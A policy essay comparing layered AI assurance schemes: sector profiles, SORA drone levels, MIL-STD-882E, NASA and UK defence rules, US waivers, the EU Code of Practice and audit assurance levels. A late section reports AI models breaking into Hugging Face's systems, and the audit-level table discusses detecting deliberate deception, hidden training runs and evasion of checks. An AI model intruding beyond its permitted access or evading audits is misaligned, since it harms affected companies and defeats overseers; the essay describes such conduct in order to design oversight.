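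The evaluation laboratory atsec saw both a benefit and a risk in this change. atsec (2013) argued that profile authors should specify tests for their technology, because it made little sense for evaluators to follow a vague general calculation of an attacker's capability. A few months earlier, the laboratory's *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012) had warned that an evaluation reduced to a checklist "has no value at all". That is too strong, since even a checklist catches some faults, but the danger is real for learned components because a developer who knows exactly which test scenes are on the list can train the model on similar ones.

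The change wasn't universal. Common Criteria's *Archived Protection Profiles* includes a US profile from 2009 at EAL4 with additions and one from 2014 with no EAL, but also a German profile from 2015 at EAL3 with additions.

International recognition has moved towards profiles too. Thirty-one nations used the arrangement in 2023, and Cyprus joined in August 2025 as a country that accepts other members' certificates, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. Members recognise evaluations against the profiles listed in Common Criteria's *Collaborative Protection Profiles (cPP) and Supporting Documents (SD)*. *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from the German cybersecurity agency BSI, explains that without such a profile, recognition normally stops at EAL2, apart from transitional cases that reach EAL4. If a German laboratory evaluates a product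 at EAL5, other members need only treat it as EAL2.

In 2012, atsec suspected that some nations no longer trusted each other's certificates at the levels they had previously accepted. This is plausible because higher-level evaluations depend more on the evaluators' skill. For the same reason, AI regulators will probably find it easier to accept each other's baseline checks than each other's most demanding assessments. Converting one sector's levels into another's is a separate problem.

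### Common needs and sector needs

A common baseline can only work if sectors share some needs. In the MITRE review, Ward and colleagues tried to collect those needs in one list. They picked the ten most comprehensive of about 50 documents and took an initial set of concepts from two of the ten. They then separated ideas that the documents had combined, merged duplicates and added concepts from the other eight. Finally, they sampled the remaining documents at random until the list needed no more changes.

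The result has 11 categories, such as safe, secure, private and accountable, and 66 specific needs. The last step suggests that the frameworks share most of their concerns, even though their definitions differ. But Ward and colleagues meant the list for every domain, so it can't show which needs matter more in one sector than in another. It also doesn't set how much evidence is enough, and it is far too long to serve as a baseline for a shop camera. They collected the material in early to mid-2023, and several of the ten main sources came from US defence and intelligence bodies, so the list may miss newer or more commercial concerns.

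techUK's *A Maturing AI Assurance Ecosystem* (2025) approached the question from the sectors. The British technology trade association held an event in June 2025 for each of five sectors.

| Sector | What makes it different | techUK's main advice |
|---|---|---|
| Justice and emergency services | Sensitive data, fragmented oversight, intense public scrutiny | Consolidate frameworks and adapt them to justice |
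| Financial services | Long experience of managing the risks of models | Build on it, with more tests for fairness and resistance to attack |
| Education | Children, tight budgets, schools that often can't check vendors' claims | Simplify frameworks and help schools to use them |
| Health and social care | Clinical harm, and risks that accumulate as patients move between services | Make practice consistent across the health service |
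| Defence | Adversaries, the laws of war, and allies whose systems must work together | Test continuously against attack, and test people and machines as teams |

techUK, a trade body with about 1,000 members, reports that substantial expertise applies to any sector, but that each sector's risks, rules and constraints determine how organisations put principles into practice. Its summary is based on discussions at its events, so it is a useful record of what practitioners find difficult but weak evidence of how common those difficulties are. Still, it suggests that some sectors would benefit more from a baseline than others. Schools that can't check a vendor's claims would gain a lot from a standard test report, while banks would gain less because they already have people who ask for one.

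The Ada Lovelace Institute found that most methods for assessing AI risks include the same five steps: identifying risks, ranking them, planning how to reduce them, monitoring them and telling others about them. The people involved vary. In Canada's questionnaire for federal departments, the project team ranks the risks, whereas in a process designed for Britain's National Health Service, a panel of patients, doctors and nurses ranks them. A baseline could require the ranking and let each sector choose who does it.

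### Writing the additions

A requirement belongs in the baseline if developers in every sector can meet it in much the same way. Keeping a record of model versions qualifies, but meeting a minimum accuracy does not, because a detection system that misses one person in a hundred may be acceptable in a shop and dangerous in a car.

The sector regulator is best placed to write a sector profile, with help from manufacturers and test laboratories, as in Common Criteria. It should have to use the baseline's vocabulary, because profiles that define "failure" differently would be hard to compare. ANSI's *NTIA Publishes AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024) identifies the sectors' different terms as an obstacle to AI standards. Where a sector has no regulator, as with recruitment software in most countries, the cross-sector body would have to write the profile.

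The hardest choice is whether a sector profile may remove baseline requirements. Forbidding this would limit the baseline to requirements that suit even the most unusual sector, but allowing it freely might let an industry with influence over its regulator escape any requirement it finds expensive. A sensible compromise would allow removal only when a requirement cannot apply or when sector law already gives equal protection. The EU's Omnibus uses the second test when it lets the Commission limit AI Act duties for certain products. Some people would go further and let the person responsible for a mission tailor the requirements.

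Regulators also need to decide which certificates to accept. NIST hopes its common framework will let agencies accept each other's assessment evidence and decisions to approve systems. Across sectors, it would be safer to start by accepting only the evidence. For example, a hospital regulator could accept a car regulator's finding that a detector's test images were new to the model, without accepting that the detector is safe for hospitals.

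### A layered framework for the person detector

The following framework is an illustration, and no regulator uses it. Its baseline has five requirements for every developer of an AI product:

1. State the product's intended use and operating domain.
2. Record each model version in service and the data used to train it.
3. Test each version on new data and give customers the error rates.
4. Review the level and repeat the relevant tests when the model or its use changes.
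5. Report serious incidents to a shared registry.

Three levels then determine who checks the product. As with the warehouse door, the developer classifies it without counting any protective measures.

| Level | Worst likely result of an error | Who checks | What they check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inconvenience or a modest loss | The developer | The five baseline requirements |
| 2 | Injury that heals, or serious harm to someone's rights or finances | A separate team in the same company | The baseline, plus tests where people will use the product |
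| 3 | Death or lasting injury | An outside assessor | Everything in level 2, plus the assessor's own tests on data the developer has never seen |

Two of the detector's customers would work under these sector profiles:

| | Hospital profile | Shop security profile |
|---|---|---|
| Usual level | 3, because a patient with a head injury could die on the floor | 1, because a missed intruder usually costs the shop some stock |
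| What counts as a miss | No call to a nurse within 30 seconds of a fall | No alert within 30 seconds of a person entering the picture |
| Test conditions | Dim rooms, blankets, wheelchairs | The shop's lighting after closing time |
| Pass mark | Fewer than one miss in 100 falls, with 95% confidence | None, but the shop sees the measured rate |
| Additions | An alarm if something blocks the camera | Level 2 if software identifies people by their faces |
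| Removals | The separate incident report, because the medical regulator already receives one and forwards it | None |

The hospital's pass mark determines how many falls the monitor's maker must stage. If the true miss rate is *p* and the falls are independent, the chance of detecting all of *n* falls is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1%, this chance drops below 5% when *n* reaches 299, so the maker needs 299 staged falls without a miss. If the monitor misses one, the maker needs 473 falls in total.

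The detector's supplier can prepare the version record, the description of the training data and a general test report once, and give them to both customers. The camera's maker then has little left to do except test the product at night. The monitor's maker still has to stage hundreds of falls and pay an assessor, so the shared layer saves the least money where the risk is highest. If the supplier retrains the detector for a carmaker, both customers must repeat their tests before they accept the new version, which might take the camera's maker an afternoon and the monitor's maker several weeks.

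A common baseline is more useful when a product's use changes. Suppose a shopkeeper adds software to a camera so that it compares faces with a list of banned customers. A wrong match could get an innocent person thrown out or reported to the police, so the camera moves to level 2. An inspector can compare the new use with the maker's original statement of intended use. Under a law that covers only high-risk systems, that statement might not exist.

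### Too thin or too heavy

Critics can say that a baseline light enough for every product protects nobody. In the framework above, a security camera that misses half of all intruders would pass at level 1 as long as its maker reported the rate honestly. Supporters would reply that a shopkeeper can compare the reported rates and buy a better camera. That reply is fair when the buyer suffers the loss, but it doesn't help a job applicant, who neither chooses the hiring tool nor sees its error rate. People in that position depend on the additional requirements, which apply only if the classification rule puts the tool at a high enough level.

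A common scale can also fit some of its users badly. Clayton State University's *FIPS 199* says that definitions developed for bodies such as the US Army and the CIA don't scale well to a university, and replaces them with its own definitions of low, moderate and high impact. That may be sensible for the university, but its "high" no longer means the same as a federal agency's. NIST acknowledges that its baselines assume staff and resources that small businesses and local governments may not have.

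In sectors that already have strict rules, the more likely problem is duplication. A bank that has validated a credit model for its supervisor would gain little by writing a second file for an AI authority, and medical device makers already complain of such duplication under the AI Act. The cross-sector body could compare each sector's law with the baseline once and then accept the sector's approval as proof that the shared requirements are met. This would follow techUK's advice to build on established practice instead of creating new frameworks. Medical devices might then face only a few extra requirements, for example on bias in training data. Recruitment software would have to meet the whole baseline because it has no sector approval.

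## The case for levels set by the mission

A rescue drone might harm no one if it crashes in a field but kill someone if it crashes in a shopping street. A sector profile would treat both flights the same way, so drone regulators, defence ministries and space agencies base many of their requirements on the operation. They also expect a named person responsible for the mission to accept the remaining risk.

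The best reason to involve that person is that refusing a system can also lead to deaths. If a test laboratory holds back a search drone for another month of trials and a flood comes during that month, the head of the search team has to explain why nobody found the survivors. The head of the team also knows what the developer and the sector regulator don't, such as which streets people have left and whether a helicopter will be sharing the airspace.

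### A rescue drone over a field and a city

JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) contains the most detailed method of this kind. JARUS is an international group of aviation authorities, and national regulators can adapt its guidelines. The UK has done so, and UK CAA's *Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment (UK SORA)* presumes that applications under the British version meet SORA's safety target. The operator applies to carry out a particular operation, which receives one of six Specific Assurance and Integrity Levels (SAILs), from I to VI.

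The target is less than one death per million flight hours among people on the ground who are not involved in the operation. Deaths per flight hour equal the rate at which operators lose control multiplied by the average number of people killed each time. If a city has 10,000 times as many people per square kilometre as a field, each loss of control there kills roughly 10,000 times as many people on average, so operators must lose control 10,000 times less often to meet the same target. A higher SAIL means more confidence that the drone will stay under control.

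Suppose the rescue drone is two metres across and can fly at 30 metres per second. Under SORA, its ground risk class is 3 over remote farmland with fewer than five people per square kilometre, and 7 over a dense city with up to 50,000. The operator must use the highest population density anywhere under the flight or its safety buffer, so they can't average a village's density with that of the fields around it.

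The operator then finds the air risk class, from a (almost no crewed aircraft) to d (many), and combines the two.

| Air risk class | Ground risk 1–2 | Ground risk 3 | Ground risk 4 | Ground risk 5 | Ground risk 6 | Ground risk 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| b | II | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| c | IV | IV | IV | IV | V | VI |
| d | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI |

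The flight over the field gets level II if the air risk is b. The flight over the city gets level VI whatever the air risk. SORA no longer applies above ground risk class 7, and the operator should then consider full aircraft certification.

Protective measures can lower the ground risk class. Over the city, the operator can subtract one point if buildings would shelter most people from a drone of this kind, and two more for a parachute that meets the highest standard. Each point corresponds to roughly a tenfold reduction in risk. With both measures, the class falls from 7 to 4, and combined with air risk c this gives level IV. If the crew also keeps the drone in sight, the air risk drops to b and the level to III.

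The level determines how robustly the operator must meet each of 17 safety objectives, which cover matters such as crew training, maintenance and recovery from human error.

| Required robustness | Field, level II | City with both measures, level IV | City without them, level VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No proof required | 6 objectives | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Medium | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| High | 0 | 4 | 17 |

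A measure's robustness is the lower of its ratings for integrity, which is how well it reduces risk, and assurance, which is how well the operator has proved that it does. At low assurance, the operator declares that the measure works and keeps the evidence in case the authority asks for it. Medium assurance requires supporting evidence, usually from tests or flights, and high assurance requires a competent third party to verify the result.

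An excellent parachute backed only by a declaration therefore has low robustness, and a parachute needs at least medium robustness to earn any points. The operator could still count the buildings, but the city flight would be at level V instead of IV. SORA lets the operator count a protective measure only as far as the operator has proved it, which is a good answer to the problem of the warehouse door's sensor.

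SORA also requires the operator to consider where a drone might go if it escaped. For the field flight, the operator must assess the area up to 5.4 kilometres beyond the drone's intended airspace, the distance it could fly in three minutes at full speed. If the area between the safety buffer and that limit averages more than 5,000 people per square kilometre, the level II drone needs a more robust means of keeping it inside its flight area than a level VI drone would. This is because the level II operator has proved less about the rest of the system.

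The method covers only deaths among people outside the operation, on the ground or in other aircraft. A drone could meet all 17 objectives at level VI even if its person detector missed every survivor, so the search needs its own level.

### Severity and control in military software

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually called MIL-STD-882E, contains a method that can grade software such as the detector. It combines the severity of a possible accident with the software's degree of control to give a software criticality index from 1 (most critical) to 5.

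| What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts when nothing else could intervene in time | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Acts with time for independent protection to intervene, or gives a warning that needs immediate action | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Issues commands that something else must complete, with several independent backups | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Informs decisions, but nobody has to act on it to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
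| Has no effect on safety | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A catastrophic accident is one that could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million.

Each index comes with a level of rigour, meaning the minimum work needed to assess the software:

- At index 1, engineers analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests.
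- At index 2, they can leave out the code analysis.
- At index 3, they can also leave out the design analysis.
- At index 4, they only run tests specific to safety.
- At index 5, they have no further safety work to do.

Suppose an army uses the detector to brake a driverless supply truck. A missed pedestrian could die and nobody is on board to intervene, so the index is 1. Adding a safety driver with time to brake doesn't change the index, because the top two rows give the same index for catastrophic accidents. If planners use the same detector only to mark people on a map before choosing a route, the index is 3.

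Index 1 is awkward for a neural network, since reading its code reveals little about what it has learned. But the standard has a useful rule that prevents missing evidence from making a system look safer. If a programme doesn't complete the tasks for index 1, it must record the gap as a high risk. The programme manager then decides whether to pay for the work or prepare a formal request for someone to accept the risk. The gap counts as a serious risk at index 2, medium at 3 and low at 4.

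Under Pentagon acquisition policy, a military service's acquisition executive accepts high risks, a programme executive officer accepts serious ones and the programme manager accepts the rest. A user representative must formally agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk. Programmes can tailor the tables, but they must derive the new versions from the originals and get formal approval. The Space and Missile Systems Center's *Tailoring for MIL-STD-882E Including SMC Safety Requirements* (2019) adapts the standard for military space programmes.

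The standard is still in use. The Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) is an amended edition, and the Department of the Air Force (2026) referred to MIL-STD-882E in a safety supplement in May. Slides from NDIA (2024), a defence industry association, report that a working group found 62 gaps in the standard, and they discuss a possible successor, MIL-STD-882F.

### Lost missions and lost lives at NASA

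NASA separates the importance of a mission from the danger to people. Its software engineering requirements, NPR 7150.2, sort software into six classes by use. Class A is for spacecraft that carry people, class B is for other spacecraft and large aircraft, and so on down to class F for office computing. A program that picks a safe landing site would be class A on a crewed lander and class B on a robotic one.

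NASA uses a second scale, in NPR 8705.4, to sort uncrewed missions into risk classes A to D by priority, cost, complexity and planned lifetime. It tolerates very little risk of failure in class A and much more in class D, a class suited to cheap technology demonstrations. The James Webb Space Telescope is a class A mission, but because it carries no crew, its flight software is not class A.

Class D makes sense because NASA mostly risks its own money and data. Risks to people require more approvals. Under the agency's rules for space flight programmes, engineers or safety officials independent of the project must agree that the risk is acceptable, the people who will face it must consent, and the responsible manager must accept it. Unlike an astronaut, a pedestrian under a drone can't give that consent.

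### Matching confidence to reliance in UK defence

The UK Ministry of Defence's rules for military AI, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024), require confidence in a system to match the reliance that people place on it in a particular context. The rules have no scale of assurance levels, and whoever owns the risk judges whether the evidence is good enough. This approach suits unusual missions, but two owners could reach different conclusions from the same test report.

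The UK does set the level of approval for each use according to its ethical risk, which is rated on impact and likelihood. Large units, such as one of the armed services, handle minor and moderate risks themselves. More serious risks go to central oversight, and the gravest go to the ministry's second most senior civil servant or, exceptionally, to ministers. Weapons and contentious uses get special attention.

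The rating is based on residual risk, so a team that overestimates a safeguard can keep the decision at too low a level. SORA's rule about proving each measure would help prevent this.

JSP 936 also shows why a mission may need stricter requirements than the civilian product met. If the ministry bought the rescue drone for military use, it would have to identify the "military delta", the difference between the conditions the drone was designed for and those it would face in service. For example, an enemy might jam the drone or hide people from it, which wouldn't happen in a search for flood survivors. The ministry would then test how much the drone's performance dropped.

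A team that can't meet a requirement must assess and manage the additional risk. Each major organisation in the ministry has appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance, according to the UK Defence Journal. When a system moves to another organisation, that organisation's officer must understand and accept the risk of using it. The ministry describes much of JSP 936 as an ideal end state and tells teams that fall short to plan how they will comply.

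### A US federal baseline with waivers

The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, requires US civilian agencies to follow minimum practices for "high-impact AI", meaning AI whose use by an agency could have significant effects. Officials can waive these practices, and national security systems are exempt.

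FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* lists the practices as testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring for harm, staff training, fail-safes, a way to appeal and a way for users to give feedback. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt them or stop using the system.

An agency's Chief AI Officer can waive a required practice, but must first determine that following it would "create an unacceptable impediment" to a critical operation for that system and context. The agency must publish its waivers, track them centrally and report them to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), according to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) also asks for information about waivers alongside each agency's annual inventory of AI uses.

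The disclosure rules are good, but the Chief AI Officer is a questionable choice to decide on waivers, because that officer also has to promote AI within the agency and so has a reason to grant them. NASA's independent officials are better placed to refuse waivers.

Agencies have rarely used these waivers. FedScoop found one at the Department of Energy, for a tool that searches Los Alamos National Laboratory documents for lessons from past work. The waiver removed the independent review, although the department didn't classify the tool as high-impact. The department also changed two Microsoft Copilot tools at another laboratory from high-impact to not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. These changes may have been correct, since an office assistant probably isn't high-impact in most uses. But they removed every minimum practice at once,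 whereas a waiver may remove only one. A framework should therefore require as much justification for lowering a system's classification as for waiving a requirement.

### Rules for tailoring to a mission

A shared framework could combine the best parts of these schemes. The head of a mission should be able to raise any requirement without asking permission, and a difference in conditions is enough to justify it. Lowering a requirement needs stricter rules, which depend on who would be hurt if the decision were wrong.

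| Requirement | Can the mission lower it? | Evidence | Who approves | When the permission ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records of intended use, model versions and serious incidents | No | | | |
| Protection of people outside the mission | Only if fewer people are exposed or another measure protects them | Current data on who is exposed, and tests of the measure | The regulator | When the exposure or the measure changes |
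| Tests in the mission's conditions | They can be postponed | A short trial, the reason the full test can't wait, and limits on use | The head of the mission and an independent assessor | On a fixed date, at the end of the mission or with a new model version, whichever comes first |
| Performance that affects only the mission's own success | Yes | An estimate of what the mission could lose | The head of the mission | At the end of the mission |

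Records stay compulsory because they cost little and nobody can investigate an accident without them. The second row follows SORA, in which the operator can lower the level by changing the operation or proving a measure, but not by arguing that the flight is important. In every row, a skipped task should count as a risk that someone must sign for, as in MIL-STD-882E. The mission should also publish each permission, or give it to an outside overseer if it must stay secret.

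Suppose a river floods a city at night, and the search team has a detector that its developer has tested only over open ground in daylight. The flight and the search need separate decisions. If an evacuation has reduced the population density from 50,000 to under 500 people per square kilometre, the ground risk class could fall from 7 to 5 and the flight's level from VI to IV. The aviation authority would have to accept the evidence for the lower density, and the team would still have to meet all the objectives for level IV.

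For the search, the team runs a short trial with 50 volunteers in dark streets, and the detector finds 40. With so few people, the true detection rate could easily be as low as 70%. The head of the mission and an independent assessor therefore allow the detector to add places to the search list, but not to remove any. A false alarm wastes some time, and a miss leaves the team no worse off than it would be without the detector. The permission lasts for seven days or until the search ends, whichever is sooner, and the developer still has to complete the night tests before the detector can have a larger role.

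These rules work only if someone has authority over the mission and answers for its results. Rescue services and armies have such people, but an employer who accepts the risks of a hiring tool mostly accepts them on behalf of applicants. In such cases the second row should apply, and a regulator should decide.

### Urgency as a standing excuse

Critics of mission levels fear that urgency will become a permanent reason to lower requirements. Commanders and rescue chiefs can nearly always say that lives depend on acting now, and they see the harm from delay sooner than the harm from a bad system. JSP 936 accepts that ethical risks may sometimes require trade-offs with military effectiveness.

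Supporters reply that people will bypass a baseline that allows no exceptions. A search team that can't get permission to use a detector might use it anyway on someone's phone, with no record of the version or its errors. A formal exception at least gives investigators a document to read and a named person to question.

The US experience gives some support to both sides. The small number of waivers suggests that officials don't automatically claim urgency when they have to do so in public. But it is still early, and the policy analyst Quinn Anex-Ries told FedScoop that more waivers could appear as agencies refine their approach. The reclassifications also show that a waiver process doesn't close the other ways out of the baseline.

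The supporters' reply justifies short exceptions, but not a series of identical ones. A second request for the same reason should go to a more senior approver, with the results from the first period attached. A third should go to the regulator, who could refuse the request, or change the requirement if it has proved unreasonable. If a rescue service searches in the dark every month, night searches are part of the detector's intended use, and the developer should test it properly for that use.

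## The case for levels on the model and its developer

Sector regulators and the heads of missions judge a system by its intended use, and the AI Act's list of high-risk uses works the same way. Some people think this assessment comes too late for a general-purpose model, and want a level that applies to the model itself and the company that trains it. A model that can find and exploit software flaws can help a criminal, whether its developer sells it for writing code or for answering customers' questions. A thief who copies its weights can run it without any of the developer's safeguards. The developer can also use the model internally long before it has any customers.

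Internal use has already led to a serious incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role". That model wasn't on sale, so a product regulator would have had nothing to classify. Brundage and colleagues also report that thieves have taken research-related intellectual property from at least two leading AI companies, and they think there are probably many more cases.

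Upstream levels could also save work. Without them, a hundred hospital suppliers might each test the same language model for dangerous capabilities, and few would have the access or staff to do it well. The person detector doesn't need this kind of upstream level, because it only detects people and can't help anyone write malware.

### The EU's systemic-risk category

The AI Act has a separate category for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. Because capabilities are hard to define in law, Article 51, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Commission can also designate other models.

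Engineers often estimate this number by multiplying the model's parameters (internal variables) by the tokens (fragments of text) in its training data, then multiplying by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens takes 1.02 × 10²⁵ and crosses the threshold, though users would hardly notice the difference. The threshold is crude, but a developer can work out before training whether a model will cross it.

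Developers of these models can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice. According to the text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer that signs the Code agrees to do the following:

1. Analyse four specified risks, and any others it identifies. The four are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, loss of human control over the model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people.
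2. Set measurable tiers of capability for each specified risk, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached, and describe the safeguards that each tier requires.
3. Test the model, leave a safety margin for errors, and proceed only if the risks are acceptable.
4. Protect the model against theft, including by outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend.
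5. Give the EU's AI Office a report on the model by the time it goes on the market, and normally update the report at least every six months for the most capable models.
6. Report serious incidents, within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers decide how much risk is acceptable but have to fix the tiers in advance, so that they can't adjust them just before a launch. This constraint is fairly weak, because a developer can still revise its tiers if it records how and why and gives the AI Office the new version. Two developers can also accept different risks from equally capable models, whereas aircraft manufacturers can't choose how often a catastrophic failure may happen.

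The duties also extend to the company's management. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that a developer must allocate: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Under the arrangement the Code presumes sufficient, the executive who monitors the risks can't also run research or product development.

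The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Three weeks later, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

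It is less clear whether the Act covers a model like the one in the Hugging Face incident. The article on scope in Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended law mentions companies that place general-purpose models on the market. Andrš argues that models a company never releases may still fall under the Act. The Code includes a developer's own use of its models, but it is voluntary and can't determine what the law covers.

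### Developers' own frameworks

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) recounts that many leading developers had already published risk frameworks after making commitments at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024. These frameworks work as conditional promises. For example, a company might promise that if a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the company will block such requests and strengthen its defences against theft before releasing the model.

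The voluntary frameworks and the law are becoming more alike. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a template for such frameworks, based mainly on the EU's Code and partly on a Californian law (METR, 2025). It warns that following the template may not reduce risks to acceptable levels.

Anthropic's framework includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which applies whether the company observes the speed-up or only expects it. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing in November 2026 that it had met this threshold because of what it expected from future models. Counting expected progress is sensible, since good safeguards can take months to build. But in the same month, METR reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had issued in August and concluded that it understated the acceleration. If a developer decides when it has crossed its own threshold, someone outside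 the company should check that decision.

Company frameworks also leave gaps. Brundage and colleagues compared policies from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic with the EU's Code. They judged that the policies fully cover information security but only partly cover deliberate misuse and unintended behaviour, while the Code fully covers all three.

### Tiers based on expected harm

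*Risk Tiers* reports on a meeting of experts from government, industry, academia and civil society, convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It recommends basing tiers on expected harm, not on capability alone. For example, two models that each solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks have the same capability score, but a model open to anyone will probably cause more harm than one open only to vetted security teams.

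Caputo and colleagues would use numerical estimates where the data allow. They think cybersecurity is a good place to start, because organisations already report attacks and minor harms will probably appear before major ones. Where numbers would be meaningless, they would define tiers by scenarios. Partial signs of a harmful scenario would put a model in a lower tier, and the full scenario would put it in the highest. If neither method worked, they would fall back on capability alone.

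They also want a safety buffer at each boundary, with larger buffers for less precise measurements and more serious tiers. If a tier begins at 50% on the hacking tasks and the test could be wrong by eight points, a model that scores 43% should go into that tier.

Developers should assign a tier before training and review it during training, after training and after release. The initial tier is based on a forecast and determines how well the developer must protect the weights, which could be stolen before final testing is complete. A new jailbreak, which is a way of getting round a model's safeguards, might prompt a later review even if the model hasn't changed.

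In principle, expected harm is a better basis for tiers than capability, but a developer knows too little about criminals to estimate it alone. Caputo and colleagues suggest that governments supply information about attackers, and that governments and the public decide how much risk is acceptable, a decision the EU's Code leaves to developers. Until governments do both, capability tiers are probably more practical.

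### Four levels of confidence in an audit

The audit levels that Brundage and colleagues propose, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs), grade confidence in an audit and not the severity of harm.

| Level | Duration and access | Scope | What the audit can detect | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | A few weeks to a few months, with access to several versions through the programming interface and a few internal documents | One system and the decisions about it | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in safeguards | Capabilities that take skill to bring out, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
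| AAL-2: moderate | Months, with partial access to the model's internals, samples of logs and interviews with staff | One or more systems, and the company's wider practices | Negligence, selective reporting of good results, and differences between policy and practice in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3: high | Several years, with full access to models and records and continuous monitoring | The whole company | Most concealment, and major undisclosed training runs | Collusion, compromised monitoring or compromised hardware |
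| AAL-4: very high | Continuous, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | The whole company, on the assumption that it may try to cheat | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of evading the checks, and unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for developers of frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. AAL-2 is a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, such as those that produced a system in the past year that was less than three months behind the best at the time. They don't assign AAL-3 or AAL-4 to any group. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but hoped both might be ready during 2027 if investment began soon. The scheme is meant for models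 whose weights stay private, so it only partly fits models that anyone can download.

A severe risk is a good reason to ask for a higher AAL, but a buyer who sees "AAL-2" on a certificate still has to read the auditors' conclusions.

Higher levels also cover more of the company, because an accurate audit of a single model can still mislead. The auditors might examine the best-known product while a large customer uses a version with weaker safeguards. The developer might connect the model to a new tool after the audit. Components that are safe separately might cause harm together. The company might also protect its public interface well but leave the weights exposed on a research server.

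### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, from November 2026, describes two products that share an underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is for organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research, which must apply for access.

A level on the model would treat the two products alike. That is right for theft, because a thief would get the same weights from either one, but it doesn't work for misuse. Fable's safeguards have to withstand large numbers of strangers trying to get around them, while the risk from Mythos depends more on whether Anthropic vets applicants well and notices if one abuses its access.

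The EU's Code allows for this. Under the Code, one model can have versions with different tools and safeguards, and the developer's report must describe how their risks differ. For the overall risk assessment, "model" generally includes the most advanced versions with few or no safeguards. Security for the weights should therefore depend on what the model can do without safeguards, while each deployment needs its own level for misuse. Fable and Mythos could then share a security audit but would need different evidence about their users.

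### Unpublished tests in the United States

The United States has chosen to test models before release, but it hasn't published the rules. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reports that a June 2026 executive order asks companies to give the government access to powerful new models up to 30 days before release.

The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

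Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the testing framework covers models' hacking capabilities. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House met its 1 August deadline but wouldn't disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished in September, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Conner says it is unclear which models the framework covers and whether companies may share those models with foreign governments.

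There are good reasons to keep test questions secret, since a developer could train a model on them and a criminal could learn from them. Those reasons don't apply to the classification rule or to a short statement of what a model has passed. A hospital supplier can't use a government test as evidence without knowing what the test covered. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

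### What a hospital or airline supplier could reuse

Suppose one company uses a language model to draft discharge letters from hospital notes, and another uses the same model to help aircraft mechanics search maintenance manuals. A published audit of the model and its developer could give both companies some of the evidence they need.

| Subject | What the upstream audit could supply | What the hospital supplier must still show | What the airline supplier must still show |
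|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | At AAL-2, that the audited model is the one the developer deploys | Which version and settings its product uses | Which version and settings its product uses |
| Security | How the developer protects the weights and customers' data | That its own software protects patients' records | That nobody can alter the manuals |
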